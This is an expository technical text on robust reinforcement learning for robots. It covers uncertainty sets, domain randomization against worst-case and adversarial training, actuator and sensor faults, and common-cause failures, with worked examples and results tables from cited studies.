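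Some changes are easy to measure as they happen but hard to predict. Li, Adjé and colleagues (2022), in *Set-based Value Operators for Non-stationary and Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, consider an aircraft in a wind field that switches among several known patterns. If a planner always updates its values using the current pattern, the values may never converge. Suppose a state earns 1 in one wind and 0 in the other, and the wind alternates. With $\gamma=0.9$, the computed value eventually alternates between about 5.26 and 4.74. Li and colleagues prove that the values still approach a fixed set, which in this example is the range from 0 to 10. This range is a safe but wide bound because it contains every value that some sequence of winds could produce.

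A limit on the speed of change can narrow the possibilities. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, describe the kernel by a vector $\psi$ of physical parameters, such as a pendulum's mass and length, and require that

$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L.$$

Nature can no longer make the pendulum heavy at one step and light at the next. To solve the problem, they add $\psi$ to the state and let nature choose only a small change $b$:

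$$v(s,\psi)=\max_a\ \min_{\|b\|\le L}\ \sum_{s'}P_{\psi+b}(s,a,s')\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s',\psi+b)\bigr].$$

Here $P_{\psi}$ is the kernel for parameters $\psi$. This update converges, but the agent must observe $\psi$ to follow the resulting policy. If it cannot, the problem is partially observed, and there may be no optimal policy that uses only the current state.

Limiting how fast the parameters can change does not improve a stationary policy's worst-case performance on a rectangular set if the parameters can start anywhere in it. As Zouitine and colleagues point out, one of the worst cases for such a policy is a fixed kernel, which satisfies any speed limit. The limit can help when the parameters link different states, as mass and length do, or when the agent can observe or infer their current values.

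The experiments used five bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo: an ant, a running cheetah, a hopper, a walker and a humanoid. Three physical parameters varied for each body, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because $L$ was 0.001, a parameter needed at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. One version of the agent received the parameters, one received the previous state and action as well as the current state, and one received only the current state. Each version extended two existing methods, M2TD3 and RARL, which train a policy against an adversary that alters the dynamics. The table gives results for M2TD3, averaged over the five bodies and ten training runs. Scores in each column are scaled so that an ordinary learning algorithm gets 0 and standard M2TD3 gets 1. For comparison, the table includes domain randomization, which trains on randomly drawn parameters.

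| Training method | Drifting parameters, worst case | Fixed parameters, worst case | Fixed parameters, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, agent sees parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| Speed limit, agent sees last transition | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Speed limit, agent sees state only | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Standard M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |

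The speed limit made the policies less conservative. They did much better than the standard methods when the parameters drifted, and on average over a grid of 1,000 fixed settings. They also did better when the parameters moved at random by up to 0.1 per step, 100 times the limit used in training. But at the worst fixed setting, the state-only version only matched standard M2TD3, and the other two did worse. Training against slow drift is therefore not enough to protect a robot that starts with the worst combination of parameters.

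The value of the extra observation is harder to judge. Seeing the last transition lowered the drifting score from 2.90 to 2.10 with M2TD3 but raised it from 1.46 to 1.78 with RARL. The humanoid accounts for the drop with M2TD3, since its score fell from 4.02 to −1.42 while the average over the other four bodies rose from 2.62 to 2.98. One past transition can contain useful information about the physics, but the agent still has to learn to use it, and in these experiments it did not always succeed.

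The accompanying theory gives little practical reassurance. Zouitine and colleagues show that their robust objective changes by at most $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)^2$ per step if the rewards stay fixed and each row of the kernel changes by at most $L_P$ per step in total absolute difference. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_P=0.001$, this allows a change of 9.9 per step. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the return is between 0 and 100, so after about ten steps the bound no longer rules out any possible change.

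Later work has applied the idea to sensors. *TCRL* (2026) limits an adversary that disturbs the agent's observations, and raises the limit at each step in proportion to the size of the last disturbance. This growing limit is closer to a self-reinforcing fault than to gradual wear, which a fixed $L$ describes well.

### Motors that fail during a run

Actuator failures test memory well because they often begin without warning and then last. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot with 12 motors. In each 20-second simulated run, one motor lost power at a random moment. At first the failed motor kept a quarter of its torque, and the faults became more severe as the controller improved.

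The controller never receives a fault signal. During training, a second network, which estimates future reward, receives the identity of the failed motor, along with forces and speeds that the real robot does not report. It compresses this information into 32 numbers, and the controller learns to reconstruct them from its own recent observations. Gravina and colleagues tested the controller with one, two, three, five and seven observations. Adding the second gave by far the largest improvement, and adding more helped little. The controller makes 50 decisions a second, so the second observation is only 20 milliseconds old.

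The improvement may not come entirely from recognising faults. The controller does not observe joint speeds, but it can estimate them from two successive joint positions, and speed is useful to a healthy robot too. Even the single-observation version had some information about faults, because it received its previous action and the gap between each joint's position and its target. Training also varied the torso mass by −5 to +10 kg and the ground friction from 0.4 to 1.0, so a short history could help the robot infer its load or grip. The comparison does not separate these benefits from the benefit of recognising a failed motor.

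The controller kept the real Kyon robot walking on flat ground after the motor in its rear left knee lost power, which shows that the learned response can transfer to hardware. Gravina and colleagues compared history lengths only in simulation, so it is unclear how much memory contributed to the hardware result.

Results from a robot hand are more mixed. In *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a 16-joint hand to turn a cube. Partway through a run, one joint might lock, lose part of its range, respond weakly or late, ignore some commands or move to the wrong position. Their controller keeps a policy trained on a healthy hand and adds corrections from a second network. A run succeeded if the hand held the cube and kept turning it for ten seconds after the fault began.

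| Controller, in simulation | Success with faults |
|---|---|
| Trained on a healthy hand only | 87.73% |
| Retrained directly on faults | 87.98% |
| Healthy policy plus corrections, no long-term memory in the corrections | 90.46% |
| Healthy policy plus corrections, with long-term memory | 91.26% |

Long-term memory in the correcting network improved the result by 0.80 percentage points and cut the share of runs in which the hand dropped the cube from 1.73% to 0.83%. This experiment compares more memory with less, because the version without long-term memory still saw the last three joint positions and targets, and the healthy policy underneath had its own long-term memory. Both controllers in the first two rows also have long-term memory, yet retraining the whole policy on faults barely helped, so memory is useful only if the policy learns to use it during training. The differences are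 also uncertain, because Deng and colleagues evaluated only one trained copy of each controller, and training new copies might change the results.

Some failures were much more severe than the average. For the policy trained on a healthy hand, a constant position error in the index finger lowered success by 51.80 percentage points, while many other faults had little effect. On the physical hand, where software altered the commands to imitate faults, turning slowed by 17% with the healthy-hand policy, 14% with the retrained one and 13% with corrections. These figures do not rank the controllers reliably, because they turned the cube at different speeds before the fault. The physical trials also did not include the version without long-term memory.

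Memory can also help a robot arm. In *CAPABLE* (2026), Pham and coauthors report training a policy with memory that compensated for both permanent and intermittent joint failures on a Franka arm in a drawer task. Intermittent failures are harder in principle because what the policy has just learned about a joint may stop being true.

All of these policies learn from faults that the designers chose to simulate. *FT-WBC* (2026) reviews research on walking robots and concludes that training on predefined faults does not fully cover failures outside that range. Deng and colleagues tested severities within their training ranges. A policy with memory may detect a fault and still have no suitable response, for instance when two motors fail together and it has trained only on single-motor failures.

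### When adaptation comes too late

Learning a shift helps only if the robot can identify it before it ends or does serious damage. How long this takes depends on what the robot observes. Suppose it has to decide whether a wet ramp's slip probability is 0.1 or 0.3, and sees only whether each climb succeeds. To be wrong only about 5% of the time, whichever is true, it needs about 40 climbs. At ten climbs a day, that takes four days, by which time the ramp has probably dried. If the robot can compare its wheel speed with its speed over the ground, it may detect the slipping during the first climb.

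Delay matters even when the robot identifies the shift perfectly. In the braking example, suppose the floor changes between wet and dry with probability $q$ before each trip, and the robot always brakes for the floor as it was $d$ trips ago. It brakes correctly with probability

$$\frac{1+(1-2q)^d}{2}.$$

With $q=0.1$, this is 0.90 for information one trip old, 0.66 for five trips and 0.55 for ten. A robot that tosses a coin gets 0.50. Old information becomes useless if the floor changes at random, but it can be worse than none if the floor follows a pattern that the robot has not learned, such as strict alternation.

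For a walking robot, the deadline can be a fraction of a second. A rough model treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum. If its weight is centred 0.6 metres above the ground, an uncorrected lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every quarter of a second. A controller that needs only one extra observation, 20 milliseconds old, loses little time. Slow motors can cause a longer delay than slow inference. The cheap four-legged robot described earlier takes 76 milliseconds to reach a commanded position, during which the lean grows by more than a third.

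Sometimes an agent gets no useful evidence of a shift until the shift causes an accident. If a robot discovers at the top of a staircase that its brakes are weak, it has learned this too late to prevent a fall. The policy therefore has to be safe before it learns, which may mean testing the brakes on level ground first or avoiding stairs altogether. The uncertainty set has to include weak brakes from the first time step, and the robot has to accept the lower return that comes with this caution until it has evidence that the brakes work.

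## Sets built from physical parameters

A designer can build an uncertainty set by choosing ranges for a few physical quantities, such as brake strength, and using a physics simulator to compute the transition kernels. Weak brakes lengthen every stop a robot makes, both in the lobby and on the ramp. Because the simulator computes every stop from the same brake strength, the set excludes models that a rectangular set would allow, such as one where the brakes are weak in the lobby but strong on the ramp.

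### One value for every state

Let $\psi$ be a list of physical parameters, $\Psi$ the set of values that the designer allows, and $P_\psi$ the kernel that the simulator produces with those values. The parametric set is

$$\mathcal{U}=\{P_\psi:\psi\in\Psi\}.$$

*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) lists ranges of this kind for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. Its mass ranges from 10 to 14 kg, its motor strength ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 times the usual value, and its sensor readings arrive up to 40 milliseconds late. Mass enters the simulator's equations of motion, and motor strength multiplies every torque. To model the delay, the simulator passes the policy an old reading. The policy makes 33 decisions a second, so 40 milliseconds is longer than one step, and the simulator has to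 keep recent readings as part of the state.

Braking shows how one value fixes the dynamics everywhere. On a level floor, a robot that brakes as hard as its tyres allow from speed $v$ stops after a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Halving $\mu$ doubles the stopping distance at every speed and at every level spot in the building, so the set is not rectangular. If the lobby alone can get wet, the designer has to give it a friction parameter of its own.

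Parametric sets also cope with shifts that some distance balls handle badly. The load that moved the docking robot by 10 mm was 50 nats from the nominal model, but a simulator can represent it as a heavier parcel. In *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024) tested a KL-based method on realistic changes and likewise note that these changes do not fit the KL assumptions.

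### Average, worst case and adversary

In domain randomization, the simulator draws $\psi$ at the start of each episode from a distribution $\rho$, often uniform over $\Psi$. Training maximises the average return:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\psi\sim\rho}\bigl[R(\pi,P_\psi)\bigr].$$

This assumes a persistent shift, and it treats the real world as one more draw from $\rho$. Worst-case parameter training keeps the first assumption and drops the second:

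$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\psi\in\Psi}\ R(\pi,P_\psi).$$

Suppose the delivery robot has to stop within half a metre, and $\mu$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. At 1.4 metres per second it always stops in time and earns 7. At 1.7 metres per second it needs a $\mu$ of at least about 0.3, and it earns 10 if it stops and 0 if it crashes. If $\mu$ is drawn uniformly, the robot crashes one time in six at the faster speed and averages 8.3, so domain randomization leads to that speed. Worst-case training leads to the slower speed because the robot earns at least 7 there, compared with 0 at the faster speed.

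Lowering the top of the range from 0.8 to 0.5 removes only floors on which both speeds are safe. But the fast approach then fails in a third of the draws and averages 6.7, so domain randomization switches to the slow one. Neither speed's worst case changes. If the designer instead lowers the bottom of the range to 0.1, both speeds crash on the slipperiest floors and have a worst case of 0, so worst-case training provides no basis for choosing between them. The outcome of domain randomization thus depends on how the designer weights the whole range, while worst-case training depends on where the range ends.

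The third approach trains an adversary, a second policy $\nu$ that picks parameters during the episode:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Bigr],\qquad \psi_t=\nu(s_t,a_t)\in\Psi.$$

In another version, the adversary applies a force of limited size. In both versions, the assumed shift responds to the robot, as if the floor turned slippery whenever the robot braked. As in the parcel example, this freedom removes the links between states. It hurt performance in the MuJoCo tests by Zouitine and colleagues. On a scale where ordinary training scores 0, the adversarial method RARL averaged −0.30 over fixed parameter settings, while domain randomization averaged 1.68.

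Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, suggest one reason for such losses. If an adversary attacks at every step, the policy learns to recognise the attack and moves defensively all the time. Their own adversary maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \hat R_t\Bigr]-\lambda\sum_t b_t,$$

where $\hat R_t$ rewards it for destabilising the robot, $b_t$ is 1 if it attacks at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the price of an attack. It therefore learns to wait for moments when the robot is easy to topple. This resembles the limit of $K$ deviations described earlier, with a price instead of a fixed limit. The attacks alter the robot's observations and actions within set bounds, and leave its mass and friction alone. Zhang, Cao and colleagues report that training against them made the Unitree G1, a humanoid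 robot, more robust on difficult terrain and in fast whole-body movements.

### Boxes with impossible corners

Designers usually give each parameter its own range, which makes $\Psi$ a box. This is reasonable for parameters with unrelated causes, such as the weight of a parcel and the wetness of the floor, but some parameters constrain each other. For example, dynamic friction, which acts during sliding, cannot exceed static friction, which resists the start of sliding. *SimVLA* (2026), which trains a mobile robot for kitchen tasks, gives a range of 0.7 to 1.0 for static friction and 0.5 to 1.0 for dynamic friction. If the two are drawn independently from these ranges, dynamic friction would exceed static friction in 30% of draws.

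According to *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the standard routine in the Isaac Lab simulation software draws the static and dynamic friction coefficients independently, then lowers the dynamic one to the static value wherever it is higher. With the kitchen robot's ranges, the two would be equal in three out of ten draws. The bicycle's designers instead draw the dynamic value first, then draw the static value from the part of its range that is at least as high. Both routines allow the same pairs, so the worst case does not change, but the average can because the new routine makes high static friction more common. With the kitchen robot's ranges, mean static friction would rise from 0.85 to about 0.90.

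Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, specify a correlation by hand. They trained one policy to fly two racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and the other with 5-inch propellers. Four coefficients describe how strongly the four motors roll the drone. The simulator first draws a shared value between 200 and 800, then sets each coefficient within 50 of it. If it drew the four independently from the same range, they would all lie within 100 of one another in only 1.6% of draws. A shared shift plus small individual errors also suited the rainy ramps.

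However, the link is too tight for one of the real drones. The coefficients that Ferede and colleagues fitted to the 3-inch drone range from 479 to 650, so no shared value is within 50 of both extremes. The policy still flew the drone but passed fewer gates than policies trained only for that drone.

Data can also supply the correlations. A drone with four equal motors hovers when

$$4k_f\Omega^2=mg,$$

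where $m$ is its mass, $\Omega$ is the motor speed and $k_f$ is the thrust coefficient. A hover test therefore measures $k_f/m$ but neither quantity alone. Suppose the designer knows each to within 30% and the ratio to within 2%. The box includes ratios from 0.54 to 1.86 times the nominal one, nearly all of which the test has ruled out. A joint region is a thin diagonal strip across the box.

Zhang, Wang and Boedecker describe a general version of this, in which a Bayesian fit gives a probability density $q(\psi)$ over the parameters and the designer keeps the values for which $q(\psi)$ exceeds a threshold. Zouitine and colleagues add that, with enough data, ellipsoids around the best estimate of the kernel are the smallest possible confidence sets.

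Like other confidence regions, these cover only the drone as tested. If it later carries a camera that adds 20% to its mass, $k_f/m$ falls to 0.83 of its old value, which puts the drone outside the strip but still inside the box. The designer can keep the strip for the empty drone and add the payload as a separate parameter with its own range.

### How wide the ranges should be

Ferede and colleagues also compared widths on the real drones. They randomly varied each fitted parameter by up to 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% in either direction and trained a separate policy for each width and drone. Each policy made three 12-second flights around a figure-eight course.

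| Training range | Gates passed, 3-inch drone | Gates passed, 5-inch drone |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 5, 5, 7 | 8, 13, 8 |
| ±10% | 39, 39, 38 | 46, 47, 46 |
| ±20% | 36, 35, 35 | 48, 49, 48 |
| ±30% | 37, 37, 37 | 42, 42, 41 |
| One policy for both drones | 31, 31, 31 | 46, 46, 46 |

In simulations of the same flights, the policies without randomization passed 46 gates on the smaller drone and 59 or 60 on the larger, at least as many as any other policy. A designer who looked only at simulated scores could easily have picked these policies, which failed on hardware. On hardware, going from no randomization to ±10% made far more difference than any further widening. Wider ranges also made the drones slower. The larger one averaged about 8.7 metres per second with ±10% and 7.0 with ±30%. Repeated flights barely differed, but each row comes from one trained policy per drone, so the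 small gaps between rows could be due to chance in training.

Even the ±30% range was too narrow for a policy trained for one drone to fly the other. In simulation, such transfers crashed almost every time. The two sets do not overlap, because the thrust parameter goes up to 18.6 for the smaller drone and starts at 19.0 for the larger one.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*, varied one parameter at a time on a Crazyflie, a very small drone. They measured its mean distance from a figure-eight path over three trials of ten laps. The policy trained on carefully measured parameters, without randomization, was off by 0.028 metres. The table gives the other policies' errors in metres.

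| Parameter | Measured value, ±10% | Measured value, ±30% | Value 30% too high, no range | Value 30% too high, ±30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.041 | 0.066 | failed | failed |
| Inertia | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| Motor response time | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.036 | 0.044 |
| Thrust coefficient | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.107 | 0.035 |

Randomization fixed the policy with the wrong thrust coefficient, but made tracking worse when the measurements were good. The most informative result is that the policy centred on a mass 30% too high failed even with a ±30% range. That range runs from 0.91 to 1.69 times the true mass, so the training set contained the real drone. But domain randomization optimises average performance across the range, which doesn't guarantee good performance at any particular value, and only about an eighth of the draws were as light as the real drone or lighter. Chance variation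 between training runs probably affects the smaller differences here too, since with ±30% ranges the policy centred on the wrong thrust coefficient tracked better than the one centred on the right value.

Legged robots also benefit from an uncertainty set with some width. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained two walking policies for the four-legged Unitree Go2, one with friction fixed at 1.0 and one with friction between 0.6 and 1.0. On wet vinyl, the robot fell in 3 of 10 trials with the fixed-friction policy and in none of 10 with the other. This is weak evidence, because if the policies were equally good, all three falls would occur with the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten. On carpet, the two policies were almost indistinguishable.

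The difference was much clearer when the robot walked across the side of a slope. A policy trained without randomization fell in 9 of 10 trials. One trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees either got across or stopped partway and stood still. Naik and colleagues suggest that it may have learned in simulation to stop to avoid the penalty for falling. A policy can therefore become conservative under an average objective too.

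Training on a wider range than the robot will meet can help up to a point. *AffordSim* (2026) tested this with an object's position, which is not a physical parameter of the kind above. A robot arm had to put a banana on a plate, and the banana's position varied within a 10 cm window. A policy called Pi 0.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 trials after training on a 10 cm window, 5 of 10 with 20 cm and 4 of 10 with 30 cm. The wider windows also came with more training examples, 2,700 for the widest against 300 for the 10 cm one, so width alone may not explain the rise.

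Some parameters may not be worth randomizing. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* found no clear benefit from varying the actuator gains, which set how strongly the motors react to position errors. Designers still choose ranges largely by judgement. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its ranges as broad and not extensively tuned, and leaves open whether narrower or wider ones would work better.

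### Worst-case training on a real robot

Hardware tests that set domain randomization against worst-case training are much rarer. An early one is the A1 study by Zhang, Wang and Boedecker. Their method trains in a single simulator and subtracts a penalty from each value, so it needs no list of ranges. If $w$ stands for the parameters of the transition model and $\bar w$ for their nominal values, the update in its simplest form is

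$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\int P(s'|s,a;\bar w)V(s')\,ds'-\alpha\int\bigl\|\nabla_w P(s'|s,a;\bar w)\,V(s')\bigr\|_2\,ds'.$$

The last term approximates the loss from the worst small change in $w$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. It is large where the outcome is sensitive to the parameters. The version for the robot also stretches the set along the parameters that affect the value most. That shape reflects how much harm a change would do, not how likely it is.

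Each policy ran for 50 episodes per task on the A1 robot. The robot never reached a standing position without the penalty, but with it stood about as well as in simulation. When walking, the ordinary policy hardly moved the robot's legs, while the penalised one moved all four but did much worse than in simulation. Domain randomization gave higher returns for walking, and the penalty could replace it only for standing. The study reports returns but not success rates.

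The comparison is weak evidence about worst-case training over physical parameters. The A1's learning algorithm had no model of mass or friction, so $w$ described a bell-shaped distribution around each observed next state. The penalty also considers each state separately, which loses the link between states that makes parametric sets attractive. Domain randomization trained on the same ranges that the study lists for the real robot, an advantage few designers have.

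Wang and colleagues also avoid ranges. Their simulator draws several possible next states and favours those with low value. In a simulated cart-and-pole task, this method beat domain randomization when the noise differed from the training noise, but they did not test it on a robot.

### Mechanisms the simulator leaves out

A parametric set contains only worlds the simulator can produce. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes wrong parameter values from mechanisms that simulators omit or simplify, such as flexible links, deforming contacts, wear and battery voltage drop under load. The main objection to parametric sets is that there may be no value of $\psi$ that reproduces such a mechanism.

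Backlash, the play between gear teeth, shows the problem. Suppose a leg joint has 2 degrees of play, so each time the motor reverses, it turns 2 degrees before the leg moves. The leg then swings 9 degrees to either side when the motor swings 10, but only 1 degree when the motor swings 2. A simulator without backlash can reproduce the larger swing by multiplying every movement by 0.9, and the smaller one by using 0.5, but no single factor fits a walk with both large and small movements. The range from 0 to 1 includes the right factor for each movement, but domain randomization keeps one factor for the whole episode.

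An adversary that can change the factor at every step can reproduce backlash by setting the factor to 0 while the gear crosses the gap and to 1 once the teeth touch. Letting the factor vary is useful here because the effective parameter changes with the robot's movement. But the same set also includes the case where a leg never responds, and the policy has to handle that too.

Cable drag, soft contact and battery sag are also hard to model with fixed parameters. A cable pulls harder in some positions than in others, so extra mass or joint friction matches its drag in only some of them. A soft surface deforms under load, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that real friction also varies with sliding speed. Battery sag reduces torque when the robot needs it most, whereas a motor-strength factor of 0.8 weakens every movement equally.

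*Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) supports the objection in practice. It randomized friction, motor stiffness, damping and terrain, and added random pushes, but still found accurate torque limits critical on the real legged robot. Because a motor's available torque depends on its speed, the paper replayed real commands in the simulator and adjusted the knee joints' limits until the simulated movements matched the recorded ones.

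The usual reply is that wide randomization covers missing mechanisms indirectly. *AirGym* (2025), a training platform for drones, argues that randomization reduces the need for accurate modelling. Ferede and colleagues' flights support this for slow effects. Their simulator has no battery model. Each drone's battery started full and ended nearly empty, but the ±10% policies passed almost the same number of gates on all three flights. Over 12 seconds, a run-down battery acts much like a lower top motor speed, which the training range covered.

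Randomizing one factor in training can also prepare a robot for variation in another. On the real G1 humanoid, the policy in *HuMBLE* (2026) held the ankles too stiffly and stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle. *HuMBLE* then added rough terrain to training, which produces unusual landings whatever their cause in deployment. In the slope experiment by Naik and colleagues, the policy trained with varied friction and body properties, but without slopes, fell in some trials and succeeded in others. It did better than the policy trained without randomization but worse than the one trained on slopes.

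Indirect cover is therefore only partial, and it can worsen performance. In the Crazyflie experiments by Chen and colleagues, a ±30% range around a correct value roughly doubled the tracking error. It is better to model the mechanism directly when the designer knows it. *SENSE-STEP* (2026) does this for a soft four-legged robot with suction cups by randomizing the suction force and the actuators' hysteresis, the dependence of their response on earlier movements. For mechanisms that nobody can write down, Aljalbout and colleagues describe training a neural network on real data to correct the simulator's predictions.

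Fitting the parameters separately to different movements can reveal before deployment that the model is missing a mechanism, much as an empty parameter region reveals that its formulas are wrong. If the estimates differ by more than the measurement error, as they would for the joint with backlash, widening the range to include them all does not add a value that describes the robot.

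## Sensor faults and shared causes of failure

Extra mass, low friction and worn gears change how a robot moves, while a sensor fault changes only what the policy receives. Suppose the delivery robot's range sensor reads 3 metres when the top of a staircase is 1 metre away. The wheels, floor and stairs behave as they did in training, but the robot drives over the edge. The uncertainty sets described so far assume that the policy receives the true state, so a designer who wants to cover this fault also has to model the observations.

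### Observation models

In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the policy receives an observation $o$ instead of the state. The *observation model* $O(o\mid s)$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. A sensor fault changes $O$ but not the transition kernel $P$.

Actuator faults, by contrast, change how a robot moves after a given command, so the designer can fold them into the kernel, as with the weak motor described earlier. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) simulates a floating robot with eight thrusters, where a command $u_i$ to thruster $i$ produces a thrust of $k_iu_i+\delta_i$. A dead thruster has $k_i=0$ and $\delta_i=0$, while one that is stuck open has $k_i=1$ and a positive $\delta_i$. If the same formula distorted a speed reading instead, each command would still produce its usual thrust, but the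 policy would choose commands for the wrong speed.

No single kernel can represent a sensor fault for every policy. In the earlier corridor example, a fault that swaps the readings for corridors A and B doesn't change the behavior of a policy that turns left in both, but it makes a policy that turns left in A and right in B take the wrong turn every time.

The designer could still try to cover the fault with a very large uncertainty set, in which any action can have the effect of any other action available in that state. If rewards depend only on the states, every action can then behave like the worst one, so every policy has the same guaranteed return, which is the return of the worst policy in the nominal model.

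### Errors within a small ball

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced a model designed for sensor error, the *state-adversarial MDP*. An adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a reading $\nu(s)$, which has to come from a set $B(s)$ of allowed readings. If a range sensor is accurate to 10 cm, $B(s)$ contains every distance within 10 cm of the true one. The policy acts on the reading, and the world moves on from the true state. For a fixed policy, the worst-case values come from repeating the update

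$$v(s)\leftarrow\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a\pi(\hat s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr].$$

In this update, the kernel $P$ stays fixed and nature chooses $\hat s$, which appears only in the policy, whereas in the ordinary robust update nature chooses the kernel. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the update with fixed $P$ converges.

Finding the best policy is harder. In a three-state example, the best ordinary policy earns no reward once the adversary changes the readings it receives, while a policy that acts at random earns some. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also show that a stationary policy that is best from every starting state may not exist. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) takes a practical approach, training the policy and the adversary in alternation.

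One way to limit the damage is to make the policy respond similarly to similar readings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the adversary can lower the policy's value by at most

$$2\Bigl[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Bigr]\,r_{\max}\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\mathrm{TV}\bigl(\pi(s),\pi(\hat s)\bigr),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value and $\pi(s)$ is the policy's distribution over actions in $s$. The bound motivates a penalty that worked well in their experiments, but it gives little assurance by itself. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of the TV distance is about 19,800, while two returns can differ by at most 200. The bound is therefore informative only if no allowed error changes the action probabilities by more than about 1%.

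The designer still has to decide how large to make $B(s)$. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) instead starts with a finished policy and a minimum acceptable value, and finds how far the observation model can deviate before the policy's value falls below that minimum. This removes the need to choose a radius in advance, but someone still has to judge whether real faults are smaller than the deviation the policy can tolerate.

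### Stuck, drifting and blank sensors

The state-adversarial model assumes that errors are small, that the adversary chooses them separately for each state, and that the same state always produces the same error. A range sensor that always reads 5 cm too long fits these assumptions. However, the model also allows a sensor that reads 10 cm too long at one spot and 10 cm too short at the next. If the robot takes 50 readings a second and estimates its speed by subtracting each from the last, a constant error cancels out, but these changing errors can put the estimate off by 10 metres per second. Like a rectangular set, the model is too pessimistic here because it leaves out the link between states.

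For other faults, the model underestimates the possible error. Suppose the range sensor sticks at 3 metres as the robot approaches the stairs. The error is zero at first and reaches 3 metres at the edge. It depends on where the sensor stuck, which the robot's current position does not determine. To include this fault, the ball needs a radius of 3 metres. A policy that is safe against every error in that ball has to stop whenever the reading is 3 metres or less, so it never gets closer than that to the stairs, even with a perfect sensor.

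A blank camera also produces an error far outside any small ball. Drift violates the assumption that the same place always gives the same error, because readings there get worse over time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues leave errors that depend on time or history to future work.

The usual way to represent such faults is to add the sensor's condition $m$ to the state. If the condition changes from $m$ to $m'$ with probability $Q(m,m')$, then the full state $(s,m)$ changes to $(s',m')$ with probability

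$$P(s,a,s')\,Q(m,m'),$$

and the observation comes from $O(o\mid s,m)$. For a stuck sensor, $m$ includes the value at which it stuck. The physical kernel is the same in every condition.

The robot does not observe $m$, so it has to keep a *belief* $b(s,m)$, which is a probability for each combination of state and condition. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b'(s',m')\propto O(o\mid s',m')\sum_{s,m}b(s,m)\,P(s,a,s')\,Q(m,m').$$

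Some faults are easy to recognise this way. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the range sensor is stuck. On a moving robot, a healthy sensor repeats its last reading one time in ten, and a stuck one always does. Each repeat multiplies the odds of a stuck sensor by ten, so after five repeats the probability is about 99%. At 50 readings a second, five repeats take a tenth of a second.

A constant error can be much harder to find. In a long corridor without landmarks, a robot whose position reading is 1 metre too far along receives the same readings as a robot with an accurate sensor 1 metre ahead. The robot cannot tell the two cases apart from its readings until it reaches a door or a corner.

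The main drawback of this approach is that the best action depends on the whole belief, which makes planning far harder than in an ordinary MDP. The number of conditions also grows quickly with the number of sensors. Ten sensors with four possible faults each have about 9.8 million joint conditions. Assuming that at most one sensor can fail reduces this to 41, which makes the assumption attractive.

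### Common-cause faults

Failing one at a time would be a reasonable approximation if failures were rare and independent. Suppose the robot has three cameras, and each fails on a given trip with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

$$0.001^3=10^{-9}.$$

Now suppose that 5% of each camera's failures come from a *common-cause fault*, a single event that disables all three, such as thick dust or a broken power supply. The probability of losing all three is then about

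$$0.05\times0.001=5\times10^{-5}.$$

That is 50,000 times higher, so over a million trips the designer should expect about 50 complete losses of vision instead of 0.001. A fourth camera would make a complete loss another thousand times rarer if the cameras failed independently, but it makes almost no difference if the common cause disables it too.

The result does not depend much on the 5% figure. Shared causes account for most complete losses unless they produce fewer than about one in a million of each camera's failures. Few designers could show from test records that the share is that small, since they would need to observe millions of failures.

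A majority vote has the same problem, because it gives a wrong result if two of the three cameras fail in the same way. At least two cameras fail in about three of every million trips if failures are independent, and in about 53 with the common cause.

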